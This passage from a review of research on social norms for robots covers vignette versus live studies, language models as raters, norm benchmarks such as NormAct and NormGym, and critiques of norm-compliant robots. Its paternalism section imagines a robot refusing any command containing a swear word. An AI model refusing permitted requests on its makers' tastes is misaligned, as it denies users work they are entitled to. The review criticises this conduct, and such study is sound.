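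The online ratings were a much poorer guide to how many people would help the silent robot. Their average of 3.37, above the middle of the scale, suggests a fair amount of help. Even allowing for the small live sample, the true share at the door was probably no more than about 36 per cent. The question was indirect, and such ratings can't be converted exactly into percentages, but a likely reason for the gap is that online viewers knew there was something to respond to, while a pedestrian may see only a robot standing by a door. The live participants were also all aged 18 to 28, while the online viewers were up to 75.

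### Free cookies from a robot

Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024), in *Too good to be true*, tested whether people become suspicious of an offer that is too generous. They compared a vignette with a live encounter in which most people didn't know they were in a study. A young man or a small Nao robot offered a cookie, explaining that there were some left over from a meal with friends. In half of the cases, the man or robot added, "I'll pay you 2 dollars if you eat it."

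Online, 466 Americans read the offer, saw a photograph and chose whether to eat the cookie. At a university in New Zealand, 224 people heard the same words from the man or from the robot, which a hidden operator controlled. The acceptance rates are derived from the published statistical model.

| Offer | Accepted in the vignette | Accepted in person |
|---|---|---|
| Man, cookie | 26% | 65% |
| Man, cookie and $2 | 12% | 24% |
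| Robot, cookie | 53% | 61% |
| Robot, cookie and $2 | 40% | 30% |

Adding $2 to the offer reduced acceptance in every comparison, so the vignette predicted the direction of the effect correctly, but the effect was much smaller in the vignette than in person. Acceptance of the robot's offer fell by 13 percentage points in the vignette and 31 in person, and acceptance of the man's offer fell by 14 points in the vignette and 41 in person.

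The vignette was misleading about how differently people treat a robot and a man. Online, twice as many people accepted the plain cookie from the robot as from the man, but in person there was no significant difference. The reasons people gave help to explain this. More than half of those who read about the man mentioned not taking food from strangers, compared with about 5 per cent of those who met him. The vignette described only a walk during a break, so readers had to imagine the stranger and the setting, while people on campus met someone who looked like a fellow student. New Zealanders may also trust strangers more than Americans do, and the study can't separate the effects of country and meeting in person.

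Even the live result depends on whether people who ignored the offer are counted. The researchers recorded 388 people who noticed the robot but ignored it, and 17 who did the same to the man, but left them out of the acceptance figures. If ignoring an offer counts as refusing it, about 38 per cent of people accepted the man's offers and 10 per cent the robot's. Some of those who ignored the robot may not have realised that it was talking to them. But an online form whose only answers are "I eat the cookie" and "I do not eat the cookie" cannot record that someone ignored the offer.

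It also could not have recorded the 21 people who took cookies from the robot before it offered any, or the eight who repeatedly pressed its power button. The robot told people not to touch it, and most found this funny and touched it more. A few passers-by kept more than ten metres away.

A person may refuse a polite offer of a cookie, so accepting one isn't the same as judging the offer appropriate. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the many vignette studies that compare norms for people with norms for machines, because readers may imagine the human and the robot in different situations even when the wording is the same.

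### Signals and simulations

Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, showed 100 people videos of a wheeled robot signalling that it was about to turn, needed attention or had a fault. It signalled with either coloured lights or a Nao robot mounted on top, which spoke and gestured. Another 139 people saw the real robot in a Munich museum. Speech and gestures were clearer than lights overall. People understood the signals less well in the museum than on video, even though the researchers had screened off the area to reduce distractions, and the drop was largest for the lights. A restaurant that chose coloured lights because they did well on video might find that guests don't understand them.

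Judgements of usefulness may carry over from online studies to real encounters better than social impressions do. *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) compares an online assistant with a physical one that guided people through a task with wires and a lamp. Helpfulness ratings didn't differ significantly, at 4.21 online and 4.60 in person. But ratings of social presence, roughly the feeling of dealing with another social being, fell from 5.55 online to 4.09 in person, and ratings of trust and competence fell from 5.74 to 4.87.

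Simulations should be better substitutes for real encounters than films are, because they let participants act. Hümmer, Riedelbauch and Henrich (2024), in *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings*, had 29 people build structures from blocks with a robot arm, either in a laboratory or in a web browser. The researchers added a traffic light that told participants when to pick up the next block, so that people using a mouse would not work faster than people using their hands. Both groups used the same building strategies and did not differ significantly in how safe they felt or how hard they found the work.

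The researchers acknowledge that finding no difference between the laboratory and the simulation doesn't prove that they are the same. With about 15 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only very large differences, of around one standard deviation. In one task, seven of the eleven people who built the front part first were in the laboratory, while six of the eight who switched between parts were in the simulation. That may be chance, but the study can't rule out a real difference. The order in which people stack blocks is also only distantly related to whether a robot is being rude.

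### Writing down what went wrong

In *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!*, Axelsson, Reimann and colleagues (2025) use "vignette" in a different sense, borrowed from ethnography, to mean a short account of something that really happened. They want researchers to publish such accounts when an interaction with a robot fails. The writer describes the setting, what they expected, what the person and the robot did, and how it felt, then reflects on what may have caused the failure. Axelsson and colleagues suggest starting with too much detail and cutting it over several drafts.

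In one of their six examples, a panellist greeted a museum robot in a noisy room and asked what it could do. It replied, "I love you, too." She laughed it off, but later reflected that the remark could have counted as harassment if the programmer standing next to her had made it. In another, a conference visitor was scrolling through options on a robot's screen when the robot, which gestured as it talked, hit them with its arm and kept talking. A third robot recommended a wine to a customer but couldn't tell them where it was on the shelves, so the customer ignored the advice and picked another.

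Average scores can easily hide such incidents. Suppose 49 guests rate a robot waiter's behaviour at 8 out of 9, and one guest rates it 0 because the robot declared its love for them. The average is 7.84, and most readers of the results would conclude that the robot behaved well. A questionnaire about friendliness and competence may not even include a question about whether the robot hit anyone.

These accounts show that a failure can happen, but not how often it does. They also depend on what the writer noticed and thought worth telling. Axelsson and colleagues therefore want them to supplement measurements. Researchers could also turn a reported failure into a vignette study. For example, they could show people the robot hitting the visitor and vary whether it apologises, without putting participants at risk.

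### What a thought experiment can settle

A single thought experiment can expose a contradiction in a model without any participants, even if the imagined case would rarely occur. In the earlier example of a robot that adds up the penalties for breaking norms, a trivial rule about clearing plates was enough to make it interrupt the quarrelling couple. This is a fault because the designer had meant the ban on interrupting to be far more important than clearing the plates.

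A thought experiment can also reveal a consideration that the designer has forgotten, as the example of the recently widowed resident did for the retirement-home robot. But the person who invents the scene also invents how the people in it react. Most readers will probably agree that a waiter shouldn't offer dessert while a couple is quarrelling, but some couples might be glad of the interruption. The restaurant can't work out by thought alone whether that is one couple in fifty or one in three.

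Wording can influence judgments in a thought experiment, as it does in a vignette, but there is no second group of readers to reveal the effect by responding to a different wording. A partial remedy is to change one detail at a time and see whether the conclusion holds. For example, someone who imagines a stranger operating a robot at the fridge and concludes that robots should stay out of kitchens could then imagine their sister operating it.

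### Language models as judges

Recruiting people takes time even online, so some researchers ask language models to do the rating. Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* with descriptions of six fictional employees, who ranged from warm and considerate to hostile. On a scale from 1 to 7, 198 people and 14 language models rated how much they would like to get to know each employee socially. The models' average ratings correlated with the human averages at about 0.98.

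This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers designed the six people to be clearly attractive, mixed or unattractive, and almost any sensible judge would rate a kind colleague above a contemptuous one. The models also exaggerated the differences, rating the attractive profiles about half a point higher than people did and the unattractive ones about half a point lower. They disagreed with people about the order of two profiles near the middle, where a judge would be most useful.

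Asking more models might not correct such errors. In a larger test, 34 models agreed closely on the order of 12 profiles, so they may well share mistakes. Human raters agreed only moderately, and an average of language models' answers doesn't show that disagreement. Mahmud and colleagues recommend using models alongside people rather than in place of them.

Language models seem to work best when the scene is familiar, the description contains everything relevant, and the researcher wants to know the average opinion. Strimling and colleagues found that they predicted average American ratings of everyday acts better than individual people did. But in the study by Doğan and colleagues, GPT-4o was rather poor at predicting ratings of a robot in a simulated living room, though newer models may do better. Even a model that perfectly predicted people's ratings of vignettes would reproduce their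 errors about real encounters. A model that matched the Americans who read about the cookies would also have favoured the robot over the man.

### Claims that need repeated contact

A designer can choose a method according to the claim it has to support. For the robot waiter, this might look as follows.

| Claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| Two of the robot's rules conflict | A thought experiment |
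| People think a quiet question is more appropriate than a loud one | Vignettes, with more than one wording |
| The robot sometimes says something offensive | A report of one incident |
| Most guests notice the robot's signal and answer it | Live trials, including guests who ignore it |
| Regular guests come to like the robot's remarks | Live contact with the same guests over months |

Even a good live trial can't test the last claim if each guest meets the robot only once. Few people have dealt with a robot in public. Lebrun and colleagues noticed that some people were visibly excited by theirs and others were wary, and both reactions could fade with repeated encounters. One man came back several times a day to greet the robot, even though he knew somebody was controlling it.

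There is some evidence that first reactions change. In the hallway experiment by Lauckner and colleagues, people let the robot come closer on some of the repeated trials. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) cites one study in which people let a robot come closer in reality than in virtual reality, and another in which differences in distance between virtual and real settings shrank over time. Familiarity may therefore make some simulations more accurate if participants spend long enough in them.

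Irritation can also build up. A joke that amuses a guest on Monday may be tiresome by Friday, and an assistant's offer of help may become annoying only after the tenth refusal. Longer studies are possible. Axelsson and colleagues cite one that followed a conversational robot for three and a half months in a care centre for elderly people. A restaurant could do the same with its regulars and compare their responses to the robot in its first and twelfth weeks.

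## Does knowing what is appropriate lead to acting appropriately?

Suppose the robot waiter in a live trial offers dessert to a couple who are quarrelling. It may not know that waiters leave quarrelling couples alone. It may know this but mistake the couple's low voices for ordinary talk. Or it may know the norm and notice the quarrel, but still offer dessert because its task is to visit every table with empty plates. Written questions about manners can reveal only the first of these failures, and language models had become very good at answering such questions by 2025.

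### Predicting the average rating

Strimling and colleagues tested models on the newer grid of 37 behaviours in 15 situations. Each of 555 Americans had rated the appropriateness of 50 of the 555 combinations, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview, from 0 to 9. Each combination received about 40 ratings. The researchers described the scale to a language model and told it to estimate the average American rating to two decimal places. They averaged five estimates for each combination.

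They measured accuracy by mean absolute error, the average size of the misses, whether too high or too low. Suppose three scenes have average ratings of 8, 4 and 1. A participant who rates them 9, 2 and 1 misses by 1, 2 and 0, so their mean absolute error is 1. A model that predicts 7.6, 4.5 and 1.6 misses by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so its error is 0.5 and it is more accurate than the participant.

| Model | Tested | Error | People it beat | Error after rounding | People it beat after rounding |
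|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | May 2025 | 0.68 | 100% | 0.75 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 0.88 | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August 2025 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 0.95 | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 0.76 | 99.5% | 0.85 | 98.7% |

The last two columns show the results when the models' estimates are rounded to whole numbers. People could answer only in whole numbers, so unrounded estimates gave the models an advantage in matching an average such as 4.5. The study's abstract quotes the rounded results for the three later models, which are slightly lower than the unrounded ones.

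GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the average ratings. GPT-5's accounted for 91 per cent, although its error was larger. A constant error doesn't reduce the variation accounted for, so a model whose estimates were all exactly one point too high would account for all of it and still have an error of 1. That error wouldn't affect which of several actions a robot chose as the best.

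### Reading in church and mumbling at the movies

When the models were wrong, they were often wrong in the same direction. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. Some of this correlation comes from chance variation in the human averages. If 40 raters happen to give a scene an unusually low average, every model's estimate will seem too high. But this would produce a correlation of only about 0.1, according to a rough calculation from the published figures.

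People rated reading in church 6.43 on average, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.73 and Claude Sonnet 4 predicted 2.35. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of reading hymns and prayers, while the models assumed someone reading alone instead of following the service. People rated mumbling at the movies 4.00 on average, but all four models predicted between 1 and 2. Mumbling is usually considered a fault, but it may be the most considerate way to talk in a cinema. All four models also overestimated the rating for kissing at the movies, perhaps because films and novels show the couple more often than they show the people sitting behind them.

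The researchers think the shared errors may mean that some social knowledge is hard to learn from text, though they call this interpretation speculative. The detailed results support it only partly. GPT-5 erred in the opposite direction on reading in church, rating it 1.62 points too high. GPT-4.5's largest error was on waving to a friend in one's own room, which it rated 3.02 and people rated 7.72. The three models tested in August came within about a point of the human average on that item, so the error was not a permanent limit.

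Several of these mistakes also seem to be about what a phrase describes, not what is acceptable. Two people with the same norms can rate "reading in church" very differently if one pictures a hymn book and the other a thriller. This ambiguity is less of a problem for a robot that can see the book than for a chatbot that has only the phrase.

### Were the people doing the same task?

The comparison strongly favours the models because they estimated the average rating, while people gave their own views. With about 40 ratings per scene and a typical standard error of 0.32, individual ratings have a standard deviation of about two points (0.32 × √40). If they follow a bell curve, a typical person's honest rating is about 1.6 points from the average. Even someone who knew every average would score badly if they disagreed with many of them.

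By the same arithmetic, the average of about six people's ratings would be roughly as close to the overall average as GPT-4.5's ratings were. That is impressive for a system with no first-hand experience of social occasions, but it is far from showing that GPT-4.5 understands manners better than anyone in the study.

Strimling and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that both groups were estimating what the culture accepts, citing research showing that people constantly try to infer what others think. This is partly right, because the participants rated how appropriate an act was, not how much they liked it. But Ozbey and colleagues' results suggest that some of the scatter comes from lasting differences between people. Strimling and colleagues agree that a future study should give people and models the same task. Krupka and Weber's method would suit such a study, and people trying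 to guess the common answer would probably come closer to it.

Knowing a norm also involves more than knowing how an act rates. Someone who sees another person break a norm has to decide whether to say anything. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5.2, reports that the models predicted how people would respond better than how people should respond. The gap was widest for weak ties, such as acquaintances, where the models scored 0.56 on what people would do and 0.46 on what they should do. A waiter has roughly this kind of relationship with most guests.

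### Choosing what to do next in a video

A model given the phrase "argue at a restaurant" doesn't have to notice the argument for itself. In *EGONORMIA*, Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) had models work out the situation from video. They took 1,077 clips from a collection of videos filmed by people wearing cameras, and wrote 1,853 multiple-choice questions about what the wearer should do next. In one clip, a hiking partner's boot is stuck in the mud. The wearer could step into the mud to help, keep a polite distance and offer encouragement, take another route, or go to dry ground and let the partner hold on to them. The last answer is correct. The model also has to pick the best reason, and it scores only if both choices are right.

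People scored 92.4 per cent, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 53.9 per cent. On a smaller set of 200 questions that five people had checked, the best score was 64.7 per cent. Always choosing the same option would score about 25 per cent. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

The way the researchers selected questions probably widened the gap. They removed questions that a model could answer without seeing the video, and two people had to confirm every answer. This left questions that people agree on and models cannot guess. That is sensible for a hard test with clear answers, but the difference of almost 40 points would not apply to a random sample of everyday situations.

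To find out why models failed, Rezaei and colleagues read the reasoning that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced for 100 questions. They attribute more than 70 per cent of the errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25 per cent to perception. The most common error was misjudging which actions were sensible at all. Mistakes about which of two norms should take precedence made up a larger share of errors for the better model than for the weaker one, and the largest share for people.

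The researchers count misinterpreting the situation as a failure of reasoning, so this result may not show that models see well enough but don't know how to behave. In one example, a model thought that people moving furniture were amusing themselves, and concluded that they needed no help. It may have known that one should help people carry a couch. A robot waiter that mistook a quarrel for a chat would make the same kind of error. For a designer, this is a failure to recognise the situation, which teaching the robot more norms wouldn't fix.

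Examples of similar scenes did help. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the five most relevant examples from the rest of their collection, its score on new questions rose from 39.8 to 49.2 per cent. Random examples raised it only to 41.3 per cent, so most of the gain came from the relevance of the examples.

### Judging a robot's options

A robot may have different options from a person wearing a camera, so *RobotEQ*, published in May 2026, used scenes from a robot's point of view. The researchers could find only about 200 suitable photographs, so they made another 1,812 pictures with image generators. Models had to judge whether each of 3,171 possible actions would be appropriate for the robot. The actions covered safety, privacy, distance, cooperation, politeness, priority and sensitivity to people's feelings.

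Because 63 per cent of the actions were proper, a model that approved of everything would be right 63 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "proper" and "improper". Each F1 score combines how often the model was right when it gave that answer with how often it gave that answer when it should have. A model that approved of everything would score 77 for "proper" and 0 for "improper", or about 39 overall.

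People scored 89.6 on this measure, averaged over the generated and real pictures. GPT-5.5 scored highest among the models at 73.9, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.2. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 71.5, lower than Opus 4.6 despite being newer.

These figures measure agreement with the majority answer. The researchers also calculated how often a model agreed with a randomly chosen annotator, which takes account of disagreement among people. GPT-5.5 did so about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for people, a gap of 10 points instead of 16. The annotators all had advanced degrees and a background in AI and, as the researchers acknowledge, lacked cultural diversity, so agreement among the public may be lower than 82 per cent.

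GPT-5.5's typical mistakes included being too forceful and being too cautious. It approved of loudly ordering a child away from dangerous medicines, where the annotators wanted something gentler. It was too cautious about helping to protect the privacy of a man who was changing with his bedroom door open. In a separate task, models chose a place or path marked on a picture, and GPT-5.5 picked a route that kept well away from people but crossed a photographer's shot.

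In another example, almost the reverse of the restaurant scene, visitors to a counselling room have fallen silent after a quarrel. GPT-5.5 judged that the robot should do nothing, but the annotators thought it should offer water or get tissues ready. Unlike a waiter, who should leave a quarrelling couple alone, a counsellor's assistant is there because of the quarrel. Still, counsellors sometimes let a silence continue on purpose, so it isn't obvious that the model was wrong.

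In a study by Zhang and colleagues, ten participants picked an average of 2.24 of the five acceptable actions in each scene, and different people favoured different ones. The researchers had chosen these ten from twenty volunteers because their questionnaire answers differed most, so ordinary households may disagree less. Even so, a robot that a majority marks wrong may still have done what its owner wanted.

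*RobotEQ* also gave models a relevant document about social norms before each question. This raised one weaker model's score from 60.3 to 69.2, but GPT-5.5's hardly changed, from 72.4 to 72.2 on the generated pictures. Either GPT-5.5 already knew what was in the documents or they were too general to settle the hard cases. Either way, more documents of the same kind would not have helped it.

### Adding movement

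RobotEQ-Video, an extension of the benchmark, replaces the still pictures with short videos. *How to Learn from Videos through Recursive Self-Improvement for Socially Proactive Intelligence?* (Che, Fang and Lian, 2026) used 2,146 of these videos, with 17,544 possible actions, and tested eight small models that anyone can download. Without help, the best model reached a macro-F1 of 72.4.

Che and colleagues then had each model write a short piece of advice about the film before judging the actions, for example that the robot should offer to help two people with a basket if they struggle. They repeatedly revised the instructions for writing this advice and kept the revisions that led to more correct judgements. The best macro-F1 rose to 75.1. A fixed bank of general rules lowered one model's macro-F1 from 69.3 to 67.4, while advice written for the particular film raised it to 73.5.

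These scores are from November 2026, but the models were small, so they don't show how the strongest models would do. The report of the tests also gives no human score. The films differ from the pictures in *RobotEQ*, so a score of 75 here isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 73.9. The new method improved judgements about 18 of 20 aspects of the scenes, such as where people were looking, but worsened judgements about time. The models received only eight frames from each film, which may be too few to show when a moment has passed.

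### Norms that nobody mentions

All the tests described so far asked the model directly what is appropriate, but a robot at work is usually given a task instead. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave models ordinary tasks in a simulated world without mentioning that a norm was involved. In one, the model could reach its destination by using the crosswalk or by cutting across the road. The 550 scenes also involved queueing, interrupting people, returning shared objects, washing used dishes and staying out of private rooms. The model saw each scene in the first person and returned a list of actions. The researchers scored separately whether the actions reached the goal and whether they followed the norm.

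In June 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of their combined trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 per cent, and did both in 20.3 per cent. The most common outcome, in 779 of 1,650 trials, was a plan that reached the goal but broke the norm.

The researchers then repeated every scene with hints. A hint that named only a broad type of norm, such as traffic rules, raised compliance from 24.7 to 43.9 per cent. Stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8 per cent. The effect was especially large for private rooms, where compliance rose from 0.7 to 71.3 per cent, so the models could evidently stay out of a private room but hardly ever did so without a hint.

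No people did these tasks for comparison, so some of the scores are hard to interpret. The researchers checked that every scene had a plan that satisfied both the goal and the norm, but without a hint, no plan followed the norms on washing used dishes and returning shared objects. A person asked to list the steps for a task might also leave out the washing-up, either taking it for granted or assuming it was somebody else's job. An assistant trained to do only what it is told would leave the dishes too. These explanations work less well for cutting across a road or walking into a private room.

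With Gemini 3 Pro, which reached the most goals when it had no hint, the researchers tried further kinds of hint.

| What Gemini 3 Pro received | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| The broad type of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A hint that a small model wrote from the picture | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
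| A description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The most informative result came from giving Gemini 3 Pro a description of the relevant facts. The description covered objects, their state and where they were, but stated no norm and recommended no action. Compliance still rose from 21.6 to 67.1 per cent, nearly as high as with the exact rule, so the model must already have learned most of these norms. The five general norms made almost no difference, although the researchers didn't check whether the database had supplied relevant ones.

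Zhao and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is picking out the relevant evidence in a scene. This is probably right, but the description gave the model facts from the picture and, by leaving out the rest, also indicated which facts mattered. As Grice pointed out, people assume that what they are told is relevant. For example, if someone sends you to fetch a cup and adds that the blue one is on Anna's desk, you will suspect that the blue one is Anna's. A fairer test of perception would describe everything in the picture, whether or not it was relevant. If compliance stayed low, the model would have the facts but fail to identify which ones were important.

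Even when given the exact rule, the three models satisfied both the goal and the norm in only about half of all trials. The researchers used a classifier to label the failures. As the hints became more explicit, failures to consider the norm fell from 47.3 to 12.5 per cent of trials, while failures in which the model sacrificed either the goal or the norm for the other rose from 6.8 to 21.9 per cent. Some of that increase is expected, because a model can make this second kind of error only once it has considered the norm. But the increase does show that knowing the rule and considering it were not always enough for a model to satisfy both the norm and the goal.

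### A norm that no model could have read about

The norms in these tests are familiar, so a model might have learned them all from text. A robot waiter may also have to learn the customs of a particular restaurant, such as that only the head waiter brings the bill. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of learning with 50 arbitrary norms, such as which door to use or what shape a queue should take. A newcomer moved around a simple map of a café or shop among other simulated people. Anyone who broke the hidden norm received a red cross visible to everyone. After 200 steps, the researchers tested whether the newcomer could complete new tasks without breaking the norm.

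In November 2026, Claude Opus 5 managed this in 55.3 per cent of test runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0 per cent. The human figure was 88.0 per cent, but it includes only the best of about four attempts at each norm, since 50 people each tried two of the 25 norms.

When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose from 44.0 to 90.7 per cent. It could locate everyone and plan a route that obeyed the norm, so most of its failures came from not having inferred the norm. The models learned mainly from their own red crosses, less from other people's, and almost nothing from watching people behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's hypothesis was that nobody could move near a member of another group. It kept this hypothesis while others did so 173 times without a red cross, and revised it only after receiving one itself. Human participants mostly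 reported watching others, or using both kinds of evidence.

A restaurant would not want its robot to learn this way, because the robot would have to offend a guest each time it learned something. Real guests also rarely give feedback as clear as a red cross. The study is still the clearest example of a lack of knowledge, because the norms were new and the models performed well once they knew them.

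### Telling the failures apart

The table sets out the evidence that would distinguish the three failures in the robot waiter.

| Failure | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| It doesn't know the norm | It misjudges a full written description of the quarrel, and stating the norm corrects this |
| It doesn't notice the situation | It judges the written description correctly but misjudges a film of the same table |
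| It doesn't apply the norm during a task | It judges the film correctly but offers dessert when its task is to sell desserts |

Comparing what a model knows with how it acts requires keeping the model, the scenes and the norms the same. The difference between NormAct's results and those of the 555-scenario study therefore doesn't measure the gap between knowing and acting. In the 555-scenario study, GPT-4.5 rated situations like reading in church, while in NormAct, GPT-5.4 had to plan how to use a crosswalk. NormAct comes closest to a proper comparison because it varied the hints while keeping the scenes the same, but it scored only the models' plans and didn't have the models judge the same actions separately.

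Suppose a designer films 100 tables and tests a model on written descriptions of them, on the films, and in action when it has desserts to sell. In this invented example, the model judges 95 of the descriptions and 75 of the films correctly, but acts appropriately at only 45 tables. Of its 55 failures to act appropriately, roughly 5 come from not knowing the norm, 20 from not noticing what is happening, and 30 from not applying the norm. Better training on people's ratings could fix at most the few failures of knowledge, while better microphones might help with the 20 failures of noticing.

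The 30 would need a different remedy. The designer could have the robot judge each planned action before carrying it out, because asking a model whether it is appropriate to offer dessert also reminds it that manners matter. In NormAct, a similar reminder, the hint that named only a type of norm, raised the share of plans that met both goal and norm from 20.3 to 34.5 per cent. The designer could then check in the restaurant that the robot still offers dessert often enough to sell some.

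## Should machines follow social norms, and whose?

A robot waiter that judged every action exactly as its guests do would pass most of the tests researchers have built. Critics object that a bad norm can have wide support. White Americans generally endorsed racial segregation for much of the country's history, and a machine that predicted their ratings perfectly would have received the top score on a test based on those ratings.

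Bellon and colleagues count any act that violates a justified ethical norm as inappropriate, even if local custom allows it. This definition avoids part of this problem, but designers still have to decide which norms are justified, and their views may reflect the customs they grew up with.

### Reasons for a machine to comply

The argument in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) is mainly about coordination. Norms make people predictable by limiting what they do in a given situation. If a robot waiter gives way to anyone carrying hot food, as the human waiters do, the cook can walk past it without slowing down. Robots could also use norms to coordinate with each other.

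Following social norms can also prevent distress. Suppose a hospital patient tells a companion robot about a grave diagnosis and it responds cheerfully. The response breaks no law, but it adds to the patient's distress. Coggins and Steinert (2023) give this example in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*. They accept that machines need some grasp of norms, but object to the assumption that following them is good in itself.

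Leibo and colleagues make the more political argument that people with different values manage to live together because a shared sense of what is appropriate prevents or settles many of their conflicts. They suspect that trying to align machines with one set of values could impose one group's values on everyone else. On this view, a robot that ignored local norms in the name of justice would be following its designers' idea of justice. But they accept that a shared sense of what is appropriate can also stabilise bad behaviour.

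The law rarely settles whose norms apply. Fiedler points out in *What's appropriate?!* that current rules on sound signals forbid a robot on the street from saying "hello" without a special permit.

### The receptionist robot

Coggins and Steinert point out that people may follow a norm only because others expect it, so the norm can serve or harm their interests. The first of the seven troubles they list is norm bias, which arises because people easily forget that other groups do things differently.

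In one example, a company in western Europe wants a robot to greet visitors. It asks people who work in or study the service industry which norms a receptionist should follow. Most of these advisers are Christian or not religious, and they expect visitors to uncover their faces on entering a workplace, as they would take off their own sunglasses or scarves. The company therefore programs the robot to politely remind visitors to do so. Most visitors comply without hesitation, but a Muslim woman may feel that the robot and its owners have disrespected her, although nobody intended to.

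Coggins and Steinert refer to women who wear a hijab, but a hijab normally covers the hair and leaves the face visible. The rule would strictly apply to a niqab, which covers the face. The robot might still challenge a woman in a hijab if its software treated every scarf as a face covering. The company would need a different remedy for each case, because the norm is at fault if the robot challenges a woman in a niqab, while the robot's perception is at fault if it challenges a woman in a hijab.

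Choosing the advisers more carefully would help only a little. If one visitor in fifty has a religious reason to cover her face, a panel of twelve visitors chosen at random has a 78 per cent chance of including no such person (0.98¹²). A panel of a thousand would include about twenty, but they would lose any vote. The company could make an exception for religious dress, but then the robot would have to guess who is religious. Fiedler warns that adapting to people in this way can reinforce stereotypes, as when a robot speaks German to elderly women but assumes that a person of colour speaks English.

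A simpler solution is for the robot not to comment on anyone's clothes. Much of the harm in this example comes from enforcing a norm on other people, and a receptionist robot can be courteous without doing that. But it can offend by following a norm itself. Dutch acquaintances of different sexes often greet each other with three kisses, whereas British people would shake hands, so any greeting the robot chose would be wrong for somebody.

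### The other six troubles

*Paternalism* means overriding people's choices for their own good. Experts who choose a robot's norms may do this without noticing. For example, a company that disapproves of swearing could build a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word. Users would have to stop swearing to use it, even though their swearing harmed nobody. A robot that didn't swear itself would still let them talk as they liked.

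Letting users vote on the norms avoids this but can lead to a *tyranny of the majority*. If 51 per cent of users want a norm and 49 per cent don't, almost half of them will find the robot's behaviour inappropriate. Majorities also keep following some customs because nobody questions them. Coggins and Steinert suggest the handshake as an example, since it spreads germs and many people dislike physical contact.

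Votes can also misrepresent what people want. In *pluralistic ignorance*, people follow a norm they privately reject because they think others believe in it. Research on college students found that many disliked heavy drinking but thought their dislike was unusual, and drank to fit in. A robot that learned from what these students said in public would learn a norm that many of them would rather drop. By following that norm, the robot would then give them more false evidence that everyone else approved.

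Habit can preserve a norm even after people have openly rejected it, because following it is a *path of least resistance*. Coggins and Steinert imagine a company whose staff sincerely believe in equal treatment but recommend a masculine voice for robots that give orders and a feminine one for robots that help. The staff don't notice that this repeats the idea they want to abandon. If the company reverses the voices, some of the same staff may find the robots irritating without knowing why.

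A robot may also follow outdated norms. Handshakes became dangerous within weeks at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and a robot that kept offering its hand would have been a nuisance. Constantly updating a robot's norms is also risky, because the first people to abandon a norm look just like people who are breaking it. Someone who wore jeans to a formal office decades ago might have been careless or might have been starting a trend. A robot that copied such people too early would behave inappropriately, while one that waited too long would help keep the old norm in place.

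The last problem is that the technology can itself change norms. Suppose a robot nurse has an excellent bedside manner but can't give medicine or handle emergencies. Patients have to remember not to ask it for more painkillers, and nurses have to remind those who forget. People may also come to accept that machines can provide care, which many of them would have opposed if asked. Making the robot follow existing norms more closely wouldn't prevent this, because the change comes from putting a robot in a nurse's role.

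### What a test would reveal

Comparing a machine's answers with average ratings would not reveal most of these problems. The table shows what might reveal them.

| Trouble | In a test against average ratings | A test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Norm biases | Hidden if the raters share the designers' background | Separate results for each group the robot serves |
| Paternalism | Hidden, because raters don't have to obey the robot | Let users switch a norm off and see how many do |
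| Tyranny of the majority | Rewarded | Report the spread of ratings and who disagrees |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Hidden if raters report the public norm | Ask privately for people's own views and their guesses about others |
| Paths of least resistance | Hidden, because the ratings contain the habit | Change only the robot's voice and compare the ratings |
| Outdated norms | Visible only if the ratings are recent | Repeat the ratings |
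| Norm change caused by the technology | Absent, because the robot isn't yet in use | Follow places with and without the robot for months |

A benchmark that uses majority answers favours the majority by design. If 51 of 100 people call an action proper, a model that calls it improper loses a point, although 49 people agree with it. An average at least reflects how strongly people feel. If the 51 rate the action 6 out of 9 and the other 49 rate it 0, the average is 3.06, and a robot that follows the average will not take the action. But averaging protects only large minorities. If 98 people give the receptionist's request a 7 and two give it a 0, the average is still 6.86.

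Krupka and Weber's task can't reveal pluralistic ignorance, but asking people privately what they think and what they guess others think could. Suppose 30 per cent of a company's staff think visitors should uncover their faces, but staff guess on average that 70 per cent think so. The company would then know that the norm has far less support than staff believe.

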